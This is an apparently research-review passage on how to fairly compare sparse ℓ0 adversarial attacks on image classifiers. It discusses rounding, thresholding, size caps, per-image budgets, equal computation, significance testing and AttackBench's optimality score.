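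Carlini and Wagner state that all their success rates include rounding and, where needed, their search for small repairs. Bu and colleagues apparently rounded the output without the repair search, so the 10% does not measure how well the complete method works. The repair can change entries that rounding had set to zero, so the ℓ0 norm needs recounting afterwards.

After optimising, ATOS rounds the perturbation and runs the classifier on the result. If the attack fails, the algorithm resets the perturbation to zero, gives more weight to misclassification and repeats the whole optimisation instead of repairing the image. The paper calls the rounding step crucial because without it many entries would be close to zero but not equal to it. ATOS therefore measures success and counts changed entries on the same valid image, which is the minimum that a comparison at equal ℓ0 norm requires.

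### Measures that give little weight to tiny changes

The effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², requires no tolerance. For the 12-entry example, the ℓ1 norm is 30.72 and the squared ℓ2 norm is 400.25, so the effective support is 30.72²/400.25 = 2.36. Rounding reduces it only slightly, to 30²/400 = 2.25, but reduces the exact ℓ0 norm from 11 to 5.

Effective support never exceeds the ℓ0 norm, and equals it only when all the nonzero entries have the same size. Tiny entries can still raise it if there are many of them. Adding 268,000 leftovers of 0.0003 gray levels each, about the number of entries in an ImageNet image, would raise it from 2.25 to about 30.

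The two measures can rank perturbations differently. A perturbation of five equal changes is sparser than the unrounded 12-entry example by ℓ0 (5 against 11) but less sparse by effective support (5 against 2.36). The 12-entry example is also sparser by the Hoyer measure (0.78 against 0.50), which ranges from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single nonzero entry.

Duhme and colleagues may have found such a reversal in their February 2026 study. They attacked nine kinds of network on four image datasets, choosing each attack's budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. One comparison was between ℓ1-APGD, a fixed-budget ℓ1 attack, and a Frank–Wolfe attack with a norm of p = 1.01, which is almost the ℓ1 norm. ℓ1-APGD was less sparse by ℓ0 for most models. For the other sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index, they describe ℓ1-APGD as less sparse than the Frank–Wolfe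 attack in one passage and more sparse in a later passage about the same graph. If the later passage is right, the ranking depends on the measure.

Numerical precision may also affect the Frank–Wolfe attack's ℓ0 norm. At each step, the attack moves towards the allowed perturbation that would most increase the loss if the loss were linear. For p = 1.01, each entry's size in that perturbation is proportional to the 100th power of its slope, unless a pixel limit restricts the perturbation. An entry with half the slope of another is therefore about 10⁻³⁰ times as large. It is nonzero, but adding it to an ordinary pixel value in standard floating-point arithmetic doesn't change the value. The entry would therefore be included in an ℓ0 count of the raw perturbation but not in a count of the pixel values that differ.

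Effective support is useful for describing how an attack spreads its changes. Shirian and colleagues ran attacks with a cap on entry size and recorded the ℓ1 norm of each successful perturbation. They then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its ℓ1 budget. For ℓ1-APGD, which they call APGD-L1, the cap raised the median effective support from 37.2 to 90.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 215.2 to 1,769.5 on ImageNet.

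Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the effective support can't be smaller than the ℓ1 norm divided by the largest entry. On ImageNet, the cap was 4 gray levels and the ℓ1 budget was 20, so any perturbation that used the whole budget had an effective support of at least 1,275.

Effective support works badly as a budget because an attacker could meet a tighter limit by making the largest change larger. If the 19 in (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3) grows to 38, the effective support falls from 2.25 to 1.62, although the attack still changes the same five entries and changes one of them twice as much.

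## Can a single ℓ0 budget be fair to perturbations of different shapes?

A limit of k changed entries can favour one attack over another, even when entries are counted in the same unit and after the same rounding for both. Keeping only the k largest entries leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is already that sparse, but removes most of the entries from a dense one. If all the entries are the same size, the choice of which to remove is arbitrary. How unfair this is depends on whether the limit applies to a finished perturbation or to the attack that produces it.

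### Trimming a perturbation or limiting an attack

Thresholding tests whether a finished perturbation still fools the classifier after losing all but k entries. This is the right test of whether the small entries mattered. Only a run that lets the attack adapt to the limit, as in-loop projection does, can show whether the attack could have succeeded with k entries. Re-optimisation on a fixed support comes close, but it may fail only because the positions were badly chosen.

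An adapted attack that succeeds proves that a successful perturbation with k entries exists, but a failure is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better algorithm or a longer run might have found one.

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, report that clipping images to the valid pixel range can make sparse perturbations much less effective, but has little effect on dense ones, whose small changes rarely leave the range. They adapted DeepFool to find perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm. It fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels at the usual input size. But the attack didn't enforce the valid range, and when they clipped the finished images to it, the success rate fell to 13%.

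Despite the 13%, sparse attacks can succeed with valid pixel values. Clipping inside the loop didn't help this attack, but SparseFool, which switches to another entry whenever one reaches its limit, fooled VGG-16 on every image. It changed a median of 0.18% of the pixels, roughly five times as many as this attack did.

### When every entry has the same size

Attacks with an ℓ∞ limit tend to push entries to the limit, even when they take many steps. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that projected gradient descent mostly ends at corners of the allowed region, where every entry is +ε or −ε. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports results for 1,000 successful examples from AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. With a limit of 4 gray levels, 70.43% of the perturbation entries were exactly at the limit.

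Suppose we threshold such a perturbation to 20% of its entries. The entries we keep must all come from the 70% that are tied, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. A routine that keeps the first k tied entries in storage order might keep only the top part of the image. If the array stores the three colours one after another, it might keep only red values. Rounding errors from subtracting one image from the other can also break the tie, which is no better.

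In the linear model with Gaussian weights, we can calculate how much the choice matters. If every entry has the same size, the share of the margin change that survives equals the kept weights' share of the total absolute weight. If we keep the largest weights, this share is exp(−z²/2), where z is the cut-off in standard deviations. The last two columns give the margin change the full perturbation must produce for the attack to survive, as a multiple of the original margin m.

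| Entries kept | Change kept, random choice | Change kept, largest weights | Full change needed, random choice | Full change needed, largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 58% | 3.3m | 1.7m |
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 5m | 2.3m |
| 1% | 1% | 3.6% | 100m | 28m |

If we keep 20% of the entries, an attack that changes the margin by 3m still succeeds when we keep those with the largest weights, but usually fails when we choose them at random. Keeping those with the smallest weights preserves only 3% of the change. All three selections satisfy the instruction to keep the k largest entries.

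Experiments on real networks have compared similar choices. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, applied a single sign step to 1,000 ImageNet images. They gave the correct sign to some entries, chosen at random or by gradient size, and random signs to the rest. When a random 20% of entries had the correct sign, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, extended the experiment to MNIST and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the networks misclassified about 70% of the images when the 30% of entries with the largest gradients had the correct sign.

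On a linear classifier, giving the other entries random signs is close to deleting them, because their effects nearly cancel out. On a real network, this test probably overstates how much of the attack's success would survive deletion, since every pixel still changes by the full amount and the noise may cause errors of its own. The error rates may also include images that the network already got wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly add that the gradient entries they measured were fairly similar in size. If so, the choice of entries matters less than in the Gaussian model, and it would not matter at all if the weights were equal.

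### Scattered entries and full blocks

StrAttack's 13 × 13 squares divide a 299 × 299 ImageNet picture into 23 × 23 = 529 blocks of 507 entries each. A budget of 100 entries is smaller than one block, so a perturbation that filled a single block would lose four-fifths of its entries. With Gaussian weights inside the block, it would keep about 65% of its margin change, the same as a dense perturbation cut by the same proportion.

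At the other extreme, Xu and colleagues' average of 52,328 changed entries would fill about 103 blocks, a fifth of the picture's total. Spreading the same number of entries evenly would put about 99 in every block without changing the ℓ0 norm.

| Perturbation | Entries | Blocks touched |
|---|---|---|
| One full block | 507 | 1 |
| One entry in every block | 529 | 529 |
| 410 pixels scattered at random | up to 1,230 | about 285 |
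| StrAttack's average, if it fills its blocks | 52,328 | about 103 |

The 410 pixels are the average for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on ImageNet. The scattering is an assumption, and real sparse attacks probably cluster more. With a budget of 1,230 entries, the ℓ0 attack keeps all its changes and StrAttack loses about 98% of its entries. With a budget of 103 blocks, StrAttack keeps all its changes and the scattered attack loses its changes in about 180 blocks.

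A block budget also weakens a dense ℓ2 perturbation much more than an entry budget does. In the linear model with independent Gaussian weights, keeping the largest 52,328 entries preserves about 64% of the margin change. Keeping the strongest 103 blocks, which contain nearly as many entries, preserves only about 21%, because each block has a similar mix of large and small weights. To restore success, an attacker would have to multiply the remaining changes by 4.7 instead of 1.6. The strongest blocks should do better on real images, where the important entries cluster, but a block budget would still favour an attack that already works in blocks.

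### The same number of entries, different sizes

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, separate the number of changed entries, which an ℓ0 budget limits, from their sizes, which it leaves free. They write each entry of the perturbation as

δ_i = a_i · G_i,

where a_i is the size and sign of the change and G_i is a switch that is either 0 or 1. The attack, SAPF, then minimises the squared ℓ2 norm of δ plus a weighted classification loss, with the condition that exactly k switches are on.

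Switches are hard to optimise because they can't move gradually from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues therefore let G take fractional values, but require every G_i to lie between 0 and 1 and the sum of (G_i − ½)² over all N entries to equal N/4. Within that range no term can exceed ¼, so the sum reaches N/4 only if every switch is exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the sizes with the switches fixed and adjusting the switches with the sizes fixed. All switches start on so that every entry can be selected.

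They ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with SAPF and other sparse methods, and tuned most of them to similar ℓ0 norms. The table averages the results over all target classes. Sizes are in gray levels, and the mean size is calculated from the norms as before.

| Attack | Success | Entries | Mean size of a changed entry | Largest entry | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 59.3% | 549 | 34 | 87 | 3.48 |
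| PGD₀ with a size limit | 98.6% | 555 | 11 | 31 | 1.17 |
| SparseFool | 99.9% | 553 | 12 | 12 | 1.04 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 100% | 603 | 5.5 | 40 | 0.81 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 543 | 4.5 | 22 | 0.52 |
| SAPF | 100% | 539 | 4.0 | 16 | 0.44 |

The first three attacks changed almost exactly the same number of entries, but CornerSearch's changes were about three times as large as the others'. SparseFool's mean and largest changes are nearly equal, so almost all its entries must have been at a common limit. Thresholding these perturbations further would run into the same ties as with a sign attack.

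The comparison is weak evidence of how sparse each attack can be. Fan and colleagues took their reference count from the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack, which changed 603 entries in their runs. Carlini and Wagner's own runs ended with at most 39. The runs by Fan and colleagues probably stopped removing pixels much earlier, so the table shows how the attacks behave with a loose budget.

Fan and colleagues also varied k for SAPF alone. As k rose, the ℓ2 norm and the largest entry fell, while the ℓ1 norm rose. The linear model predicts the same pattern. Using more positions reduces the change needed at each one, but the added positions have smaller weights, so the same effect requires more total change. An attack can therefore trade the number of changed entries against their size, and a comparison at one k shows only one such trade-off.

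Grouping the changes can also make them larger. A second version of SAPF adds a penalty equal to the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the switches in each region. A region with n switches on adds √n to the penalty, so 100 changes add 10 if they share a region and 100 if each is in a different one. In the examples Fan and colleagues show, this version changed the same number of entries in fewer places, but its changes were larger. At equal k, a group-sparse attack may look worse on size because it has to meet an extra requirement.

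### Should the budget also limit size?

Croce and Hein illustrate the case for a second limit with three attacks on one photograph. A pure ℓ0 attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but the changes were plainly visible. A second attack, which limited every change to the same maximum size, altered 2.7% of the pixels and was also visible. A third also altered 2.7%, but its changes were nearly impossible to see.

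The third attack scales a pixel's colours up or down, within a limit that depends on how much each colour varies between the pixel and its immediate neighbours. It measures this variation horizontally and vertically and uses the smaller value, so it can't change a pixel in a uniform patch of sky or along a straight horizontal or vertical edge. This restriction reduces the attack's success rate. Croce and Hein report rates of 50–70% on standard models, lower than for the usual attacks.

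Limiting the size of each change may add few changed pixels if the limit is loose enough. Modas and colleagues restricted each change in SparseFool to a fixed number of gray levels on 100 ImageNet images. The attack always succeeded, and above about 25 gray levels a looser limit hardly reduced the number of changed pixels. This might be due more to SparseFool's search method than to the network, since the attack doesn't minimise the ℓ0 norm directly.

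Shirian and colleagues measured how a cap on entry size affects appearance, using LPIPS and DISTS, which estimate how different two pictures look with neural networks. On ImageNet, a cap of 4 gray levels lowered the success of APGD-L1 from 89.4% to 85.5% and reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. Across attacks and caps, however, the size of the largest entry correlated only moderately with these distances, with rank correlations of 0.34 for LPIPS and 0.42 for DISTS.

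The main objection to a size limit is that a small one would exclude the failed pixels and stickers that motivate ℓ0 attacks. A dead pixel can turn from white to black, and a sticker needn't resemble what it covers. Someone who wants to know whether five faulty camera pixels can cause a misclassification should not limit the size of the changes.

Limiting both the number of changed entries and the size of each change can also make success impossible, even when an attack could succeed under either limit alone. On a linear classifier, changing k entries by at most c each can lower the margin by at most c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Suppose the weights are Gaussian and an attack that changes every entry must change each by ε₀ to succeed. An attack on only the 20% of entries with the largest absolute weights must change each by 2.3ε₀, and an attack on only the top 1% must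 change each by about 28ε₀. So no attack can succeed if it can change only 1% of the entries, by at most 20ε₀ each.

The choice of cap can therefore decide the result. Xu and colleagues attacked an MNIST model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and imposed the same size limit on three methods. With a limit of 0.3 of the pixel range, all three succeeded on 9–10% of examples. With a limit of 0.4, StrAttack succeeded on 99%, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack on 96% and the iterative fast gradient sign method on 94%. StrAttack changed 279 pixels, compared with 723 and 654 for the others. This design fixes the size limit and compares the number of changed pixels, and it gives StrAttack a clear advantage without any thresholding.

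No single cap suits every model. Shirian and colleagues found that the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of an attack's uncapped success ranged from 2 to 32 gray levels across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and standard model. On two models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, no cap they tried, even 64 gray levels, kept 95% of APGD-L1's success. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* avoids a fixed cap by penalizing the largest changes, so the size of the largest change varies by image. That suits an attack designed to be hard to see, but it doesn't give competing attacks a common limit.

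An ℓ2 limit is more flexible than a cap. An ℓ2 norm of 1 allows one entry to go from black to white, or 550 entries to change by about 11 gray levels each. It still favours attacks that minimise the ℓ2 norm, just as an ℓ0 limit favours those that change the fewest entries. If the aim is to compare sparsity alone, reporting perturbation sizes alongside the success rate at each k avoids building that preference into the budget.

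### Matching the amount of change on each image

A common budget set at the overall average would be even more uneven on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On average, StrAttack changed 14,462 entries (about 29 full blocks) for the easiest target class and 80,722 (about 159 blocks) for the hardest.

One alternative is to match attacks by success and compare the shapes of their perturbations. Duhme and colleagues chose each attack's budget so that accuracy fell to a third of normal, then compared attacks limited by different ℓp norms on sparsity and smoothness, which is how gradually a perturbation varies across the image. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best trade-off, although the best value depended on the network and dataset. Their method matches accuracy over a whole dataset, so the budgets can still be uneven on individual images.

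Shirian and colleagues matched the amount of change in each image by rerunning the uncapped attack with the ℓ1 norm that the capped attack had used on that image. Giving both attacks the same ℓ1 budget wouldn't have shown whether a cap makes an attack spread out its changes, because an attack may not use its whole budget, and a smaller perturbation can have lower peaks without being more spread out.

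They used APGD-L1 and SLIDE, another ℓ1 attack, which updates only the entries with the largest gradients at each step. The ℓ1 norms matched with a median relative error below one in a million. The table gives medians, with the largest perturbation entry measured in gray levels.

| Dataset | Attack | Largest entry, capped | Largest entry, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Success of uncapped rerun |
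|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | APGD-L1 | 16 | 78 | 90.2 | 37.2 | 99.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 32 | 73 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 99.17% |
| ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4 | 117 | 1,769.5 | 215.2 | 96.95% |
| ImageNet | SLIDE | 8 | 39 | 980.5 | 502.3 | 99.84% |

The differences in peak size and effective support remain when the total change is equal, so a smaller total in the capped attacks can't fully explain them. The median capped peak equals the cap in every row, as expected, so the uncapped columns are more informative. On ImageNet, with the same total and no cap, APGD-L1's largest change was about 29 times the capped peak, even though a much more uniform perturbation also worked.

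The success rates in the last column cover only images on which the capped attack had already succeeded. On ImageNet, that was 656 of the 766 images that the network classified correctly. The comparison leaves out the other 14%, which may be the images where large changes matter most. The 96.95% therefore can't be compared with an ordinary success rate.

The capped perturbation satisfies all the limits on the uncapped attack, so a successful solution existed for all 656 images. APGD-L1 still failed to find one for about 20 of them, which reveals a weakness in its search. Matching the budgets exactly doesn't remove differences in how well each attack searches.

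The same design would work for the ℓ0 norm. One would count the entries the sparse attack changed on each image, then let the other attack optimise with that number as its budget. Repeating the test from the other attack's successes would add images that the sparse attack failed on.

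## How should a comparison at matched ℓ0 be run?

A comparison at equal ℓ0 norm should measure how often each attack succeeds when it may change at most k entries per image and can adapt to that limit. The following protocol does this:

1. Fix the attacker's goal, the unit of counting and any limit on the size of each change before running anything. Success rates measured under different choices aren't comparable.
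2. Run every attack on the same images, all of which the model classified correctly beforehand, and tune the attacks on other images. Otherwise an attack may look better because its images were easier or because its settings happen to suit them.
3. Let each attack optimise for each k. In-loop projection, gradual removal and re-optimisation on a fixed support all do this in some form, whereas cutting down a finished perturbation doesn't.
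4. Round each result to whole gray levels, run the classifier on it again, and count the changed entries in the rounded image. Rounding can undo an attack, and it can also remove entries.
5. Treat any result over the budget as a failure and keep it in the denominator. If you drop it instead, an attack gains by ignoring the limit on hard images.
6. Give every attack the same total computation, including restarts. A longer search can make a weaker method look stronger.
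7. Report success over a range of k, with a measure of uncertainty. One attack may be better at 20 entries and another at 200.
8. Report any thresholding of finished perturbations separately and label it as a diagnostic. It tests a finished perturbation rather than the attack.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* comes close to this protocol. It tunes its attack on separate images. For every success, it runs the classifier again to confirm that the label is wrong, and checks that at most k pixels differ and all values are valid. But it breaks the rule about units when it compares against σ-zero, because it sets budgets in pixels while σ-zero minimises the number of changed entries. This mismatch may explain some of σ-zero's large deficit.

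### Drawing success against k

For each image i, let d_i be the smallest number of changed entries with which an attack succeeded, or infinity if it never did. The success rate at budget k is then

ASR(k) = (number of images with d_i ≤ k) / (number of images).

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest d_i on each image, so one run gives the success rate at every k. If the smallest perturbation it finds for an image changes 37 entries, that image counts as a failure at k = 36 and a success from k = 37 onwards. Each distance found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a study of how to combine such attacks. The best possible attack's success rate at each k can therefore be higher than the measured rate, but not lower.

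A fixed-budget attack doesn't minimize the number of entries it changes. If it succeeds with 100, we would have to run it again at k = 50 to find out whether 50 is enough.

The results for σ-zero suggest that an attack can do almost as well at a particular k without being given k in advance. Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero once without a budget, and then separately for several values of k, stopping each run as soon as it succeeded within the limit. On the two MNIST and four CIFAR-10 models in their main tables, the two methods gave success rates within 0.6 percentage points of each other at 24 and 50 entries.

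Both kinds of attack can go on one plot of success rate against k. A minimum-norm attack gives a step curve that rises at each d_i, and a fixed-budget attack gives a separate point for each k tested. These points shouldn't fall as k increases, because a perturbation with 24 nonzero entries also meets a limit of 50. If they do fall, the attack searched less well with the larger budget. One can then count a success at the smaller k as a success at the larger k too, provided that the reported compute includes both runs.

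Another option is to search for the smallest successful budget on each image, which turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, does this with ten runs per image. For ℓ0 attacks it starts at k = 100, halves k after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has one of each, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the smallest successful k and the largest failed one. If an attack needs to change at least 30 entries of an image to succeed, the runs at 100 and 50 succeed and the run at 25 fails. The next runs, with midpoints rounded down, are at 37, 31, 28, 29 and 30, so eight runs find the threshold. This works only if success at one budget means success at all larger ones. If the run at 25 failed through bad luck, no later run uses a budget below 25.

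The two designs give a fixed-budget attack different amounts of computation. AttackBench divides its total computation among the ten runs, which left PGD₀ about 100 steps at each k, compared with 1,000 in the σ-zero comparison. The first design suits someone who wants a whole curve for a given amount of computation, and the second suits someone who knows k in advance. The plot's caption should state which design was used, since PGD₀ would probably look worse under the first.

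Scionis and colleagues used a simpler method for AutoAttack, the fixed-budget combination of attacks. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, where a budget can take any value, they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. For ℓ0 it is safer to leave the points unconnected, because the success rate may jump between two tested values of k.

### Average and per-image budgets

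Suppose two attacks can fool a model on all four test images. Attack A must change 10, 10, 10 and 370 entries, while attack B must change 90 on each image.

| Budget | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 entries | 100% | 100% |
| At most 100 entries on each image | 75% | 100% |
| At most 50 entries on each image | 75% | 0% |

A changes 100 entries per image on average. It leaves a total of 270 unused on the three easy images and uses them on the hard one. A limit of 100 on each image doesn't allow this transfer, so A fails on the hard image. A succeeds more often than B for k between 10 and 89, and B succeeds more often for k between 90 and 369, so neither attack is better overall.

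An average budget makes sense if the attacker has a total to divide among images, such as a fixed number of edits to a dataset. It is a poor model of five failed camera pixels, because changing fewer pixels in one photograph doesn't allow more changes in the next.

Averaging over successes alone also lets an attack lower its average by failing on hard images. With a limit of 100 entries per image, A's three successes average 10 entries and B's four average 90. A looks nine times as sparse only because the average leaves out the image on which it failed. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* contains a likely example. Its pixel attack changed the fewest pixels on average except in some worst-case tests on a ResNet-152 network, where another attack had a lower average but did not succeed on every image.

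Cinà and colleagues avoid this in the σ-zero paper by treating the ℓ0 norm of each failure as infinite. The median is then the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images, and it is infinite if the attack fails on more than half. One attack in their comparison succeeded on only 14.7% of images on a CIFAR-10 model, so its median was infinite regardless of how few entries its successful perturbations changed.

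Even when two attacks succeed on the same images, comparing only their means can miss that one does better under a tight ℓ0 limit and the other under a loose one. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that sees only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that already fools the model and restores entries to their original values, keeping each change only if the model is still fooled, so every image has a finite count throughout. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a learned rule for choosing what to restore left a median of 24.5 changed entries and a mean of 35.6. A fixed schedule left a higher median, 30.5, but a lower mean, 33.5. With a limit of 30 entries, the learned rule succeeded on 59 images and the schedule on 50, but the schedule did better on the hardest images. A paired test found no significant difference.

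### Density feedback control

The choice between average and per-image budgets reversed a ranking in Song and Jung's *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They trained generators against a ResNet-50 and measured how often the resulting perturbations also fooled ten other networks. A generator is a neural network trained to turn any image into a sparse perturbation in a single pass. Density here is the share of pixel positions where at least one colour changes.

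A generator's training objective adds a sparsity penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual attack loss. Researchers normally fix λ in advance, but they can't tell what density it will produce, so they have to adjust it and train again. Density feedback control adjusts λ during training. After each pass through the training images, it compares the average density ρ with the target ρ* and updates

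e = (ρ − ρ*)/ρ*, then v ← (1 − c)v + κe, then λ ← max(0, λ + v).

If the target density is 10%, a measured density of 15% gives e = 0.5, which pushes λ up, and a measured density of 5% gives e = −0.5, which pushes λ down. The variable v carries over part of the previous adjustment, c controls how quickly that part fades, and κ sets the size of each correction.

Song and Jung then applied a stricter measure, in which an attack succeeds only if it fools the network and its density on that image is within the budget. The table shows averages over the ten networks, five convolutional and five transformers. The column without a per-image limit combines the separate averages for the two types.

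| Attack | Average density | Success, no per-image limit | Success within 10% on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 10.00% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 21.0% | 8.0% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.82% | 27.8% | 13.7% |
| TSAA | 10.86% | 16.4% | 6.4% |
| TSAA with feedback | 9.99% | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 19.1% | 9.5% |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 10.89% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

The generators GPG and TSAA beat PGD₀ at roughly the same average density when there is no limit on the density of each perturbation. Both fall well behind PGD₀ once a per-image limit is applied, because more than 60% of their perturbations exceed it and count as failures. PGD₀ enforces the limit on every image, so none of its perturbations fail for this reason.

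Feedback raised success within the 10% limit by 5.8 percentage points for GPG and 9.3 for TSAA. But it controls only the average, and GPG's success still falls by half when the limit applies to each image. EGS-TSSA, which can change only regions important to the ResNet-50, did not benefit. All the results are for one target density and one source network.

Song and Jung also work out how much of each gain comes from meeting the budget more often and how much from fooling the networks more often. For one image, let b be 1 if the perturbation is within the budget and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it fools the network and 0 otherwise. An attack scores b·s. With D for the version with feedback and B for the baseline, the difference is

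b_D s_D − b_B s_B = (b_D − b_B)(s_D + s_B)/2 + (s_D − s_B)(b_D + b_B)/2.

The first part is the density term, which is zero unless the two perturbations differ in whether they meet the budget. The second is the success term, which is zero unless they differ in whether they fool the network. If both fool the network but only D meets the budget, the density term accounts for the whole difference. If D meets the budget and fools the network while B does neither, each term accounts for half. In the four-image example, B's lead at a limit of 100 comes entirely from the density term, because both attacks fool the network every time.

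The density term contributed 2.6 points for GPG and 3.8 for TSAA, while the success term contributed 3.2 and 5.5. The success term is the better evidence for the method, because the density term depends on where each training run happened to end. The GPG baseline ended at 11.69%, so further tuning of λ might have produced part of the density gain. The success term does not seem to come from changing more pixels. On images where only GPG with feedback was within the budget, and so changed fewer pixels than the baseline, it fooled the networks 29.8% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the baseline.

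The comparison with PGD₀ is less even. Song and Jung ran PGD₀ and similar attacks separately for each budget, but they trained the generators for an average density and then judged them by a per-image limit. As with thresholding, this shows that the finished perturbations break the limit, but not how well a generator would do if training enforced the limit on every image. They leave that test for future work. They also tested the generators on 50,000 images and the other attacks on a random 5,000. GPG with feedback beat the best of the other attacks by only 0.14 points, which is too little to mean much with these samples.

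### Equal computation

Counting steps is not enough, because a step takes more computation in some attacks than in others. A forward pass runs the classifier, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Some attacks need one of each per step, others need only forward passes, and a few compute two gradients.

AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts the forward and backward passes for each image and limits their total to 2,000. Beyond the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found during the run, because some programs return the last one even if an earlier one had a smaller perturbation.

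Restarts, in which an attack begins again from a new random starting point, use up the same allowance of passes. For the ℓ1 attack APGD on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% on AttackBench's main measure, and the version in another software library scored about 26%. The library version used five starting points by default instead of one, so it used too many passes at each budget and ran out before it could try smaller budgets. A comparison should name the implementation and its settings as well as the attack.

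More restarts can also help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this on an earlier version of its attack. Two runs of 10,000 steps each, keeping whichever result succeeded, beat one run of 23,000 steps in nine of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, despite using less computation. It seems fairest to give every attack the same total computation and divide it between restarts and steps in whichever way worked best for that attack on the tuning images.

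Papers disagree on how much computation a backward pass takes relative to a forward pass. AttackBench counts a backward pass as one forward pass, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as two. A gradient attack with 1,000 steps therefore uses the equivalent of 2,000 or 3,000 forward passes, and an attack that uses only forward passes should get that many steps. Cinà and colleagues followed the first rule when they gave a random-search attack 2,000 steps and σ-zero 1,000. The main comparison in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave every attack 10,000 steps, so by that paper's count, random search used a third as much computation as the gradient attacks.

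Attacks with different access to the model are even harder to compare fairly. Zhou and colleagues compare query efficiency only among attacks that see just the predicted label, because a query that returns all the class scores provides much more information. They plot σ-zero and PGD₀ for reference but leave them out of the ranking. Which attack does better can also depend on the number of queries allowed. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 limited to 5% of the entries, their attack succeeded on 24% of images after 1,000 queries, compared with 90% for a rival. After 2,000 queries, it succeeded on 99%, compared with 95% for the rival.

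### How large a difference is convincing?

With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 100 images, the margin is about 10 points. Running both attacks on the same images makes it possible to detect smaller differences, because images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect which attack is ahead.

McNemar's test uses only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails. On one ImageNet model with a budget of 50 pixels, the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* fooled the model on 15 images that a combination of three older attacks missed, and the reverse happened on 6. If the two were equally strong, each of these 21 images would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. At 100 pixels the split was 17 to 5, which would occur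 about 2% of the time. The overall success rates differed by only 0.9 points at 50 pixels and 1.2 points at 100.

The test accounts for chance in which images were chosen, but not for randomness in the attack itself. On another ImageNet model, the three older attacks were significantly stronger than the new attack with one random seed, but not with either of two others. A comparison therefore needs several seeds and should report the average result instead of the best. To compare whole curves, one can resample the images many times, keeping both attacks' results for each image together, and draw a band around the difference in success at each k. Anyone who tests many values of k should choose the important ones in advance, because some differences will look significant by chance.

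Comparing attacks at one standard k is risky because their ranking can change with k. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by how well they resist AutoAttack, and changing the ℓ2 budget moved 17 of them by at least five places. They ranked models rather than attacks and used ℓ2 rather than ℓ0, but the curves of two attacks can cross in the same way.

### What a best-of-all-attacks curve can show

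AttackBench reduces each curve to a single score by comparing it with a reference. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. Call its size d*_i, and let K be the largest of these over all images, so that the combined attacks succeed everywhere at k = K. The score, which Cinà and colleagues call local optimality, is the area under an attack's success curve from 0 to K divided by the same area for the combined attacks. It leaves out images that the model already got wrong. For the remaining images, the ratio of areas simplifies to

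local optimality = Σ max(0, K − d_i) / Σ (K − d*_i).

An attack earns credit for each entry by which its perturbation's ℓ0 norm falls below K. A score of 1 means it matched the best result on essentially every image, and 0 means it never got below K. AttackBench ranks attacks by global optimality, which is this score averaged over several models.

In the four-image example, the best results are 10, 10, 10 and 90, so K = 90. Attack A earns 80 + 80 + 80 + 0 = 240 points, the maximum, and scores 1. Attack B earns no points and scores 0, even though it is the only attack that succeeds on all four images at k = 90. Real test sets are much larger and give less extreme scores, but the example shows how strongly the measure favours success at small budgets. The full curves would show that B is better from k = 90 to k = 369.

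One very hard image can have the opposite effect. Suppose one attack needs to change 10, 10, 10 and 1,000 entries on four images, and another needs to change 50, 50, 50 and 1,000. K is then 1,000, and the second attack scores 2,850/2,970, or 96%, although it changes five times as many entries as the first on three of the four images.

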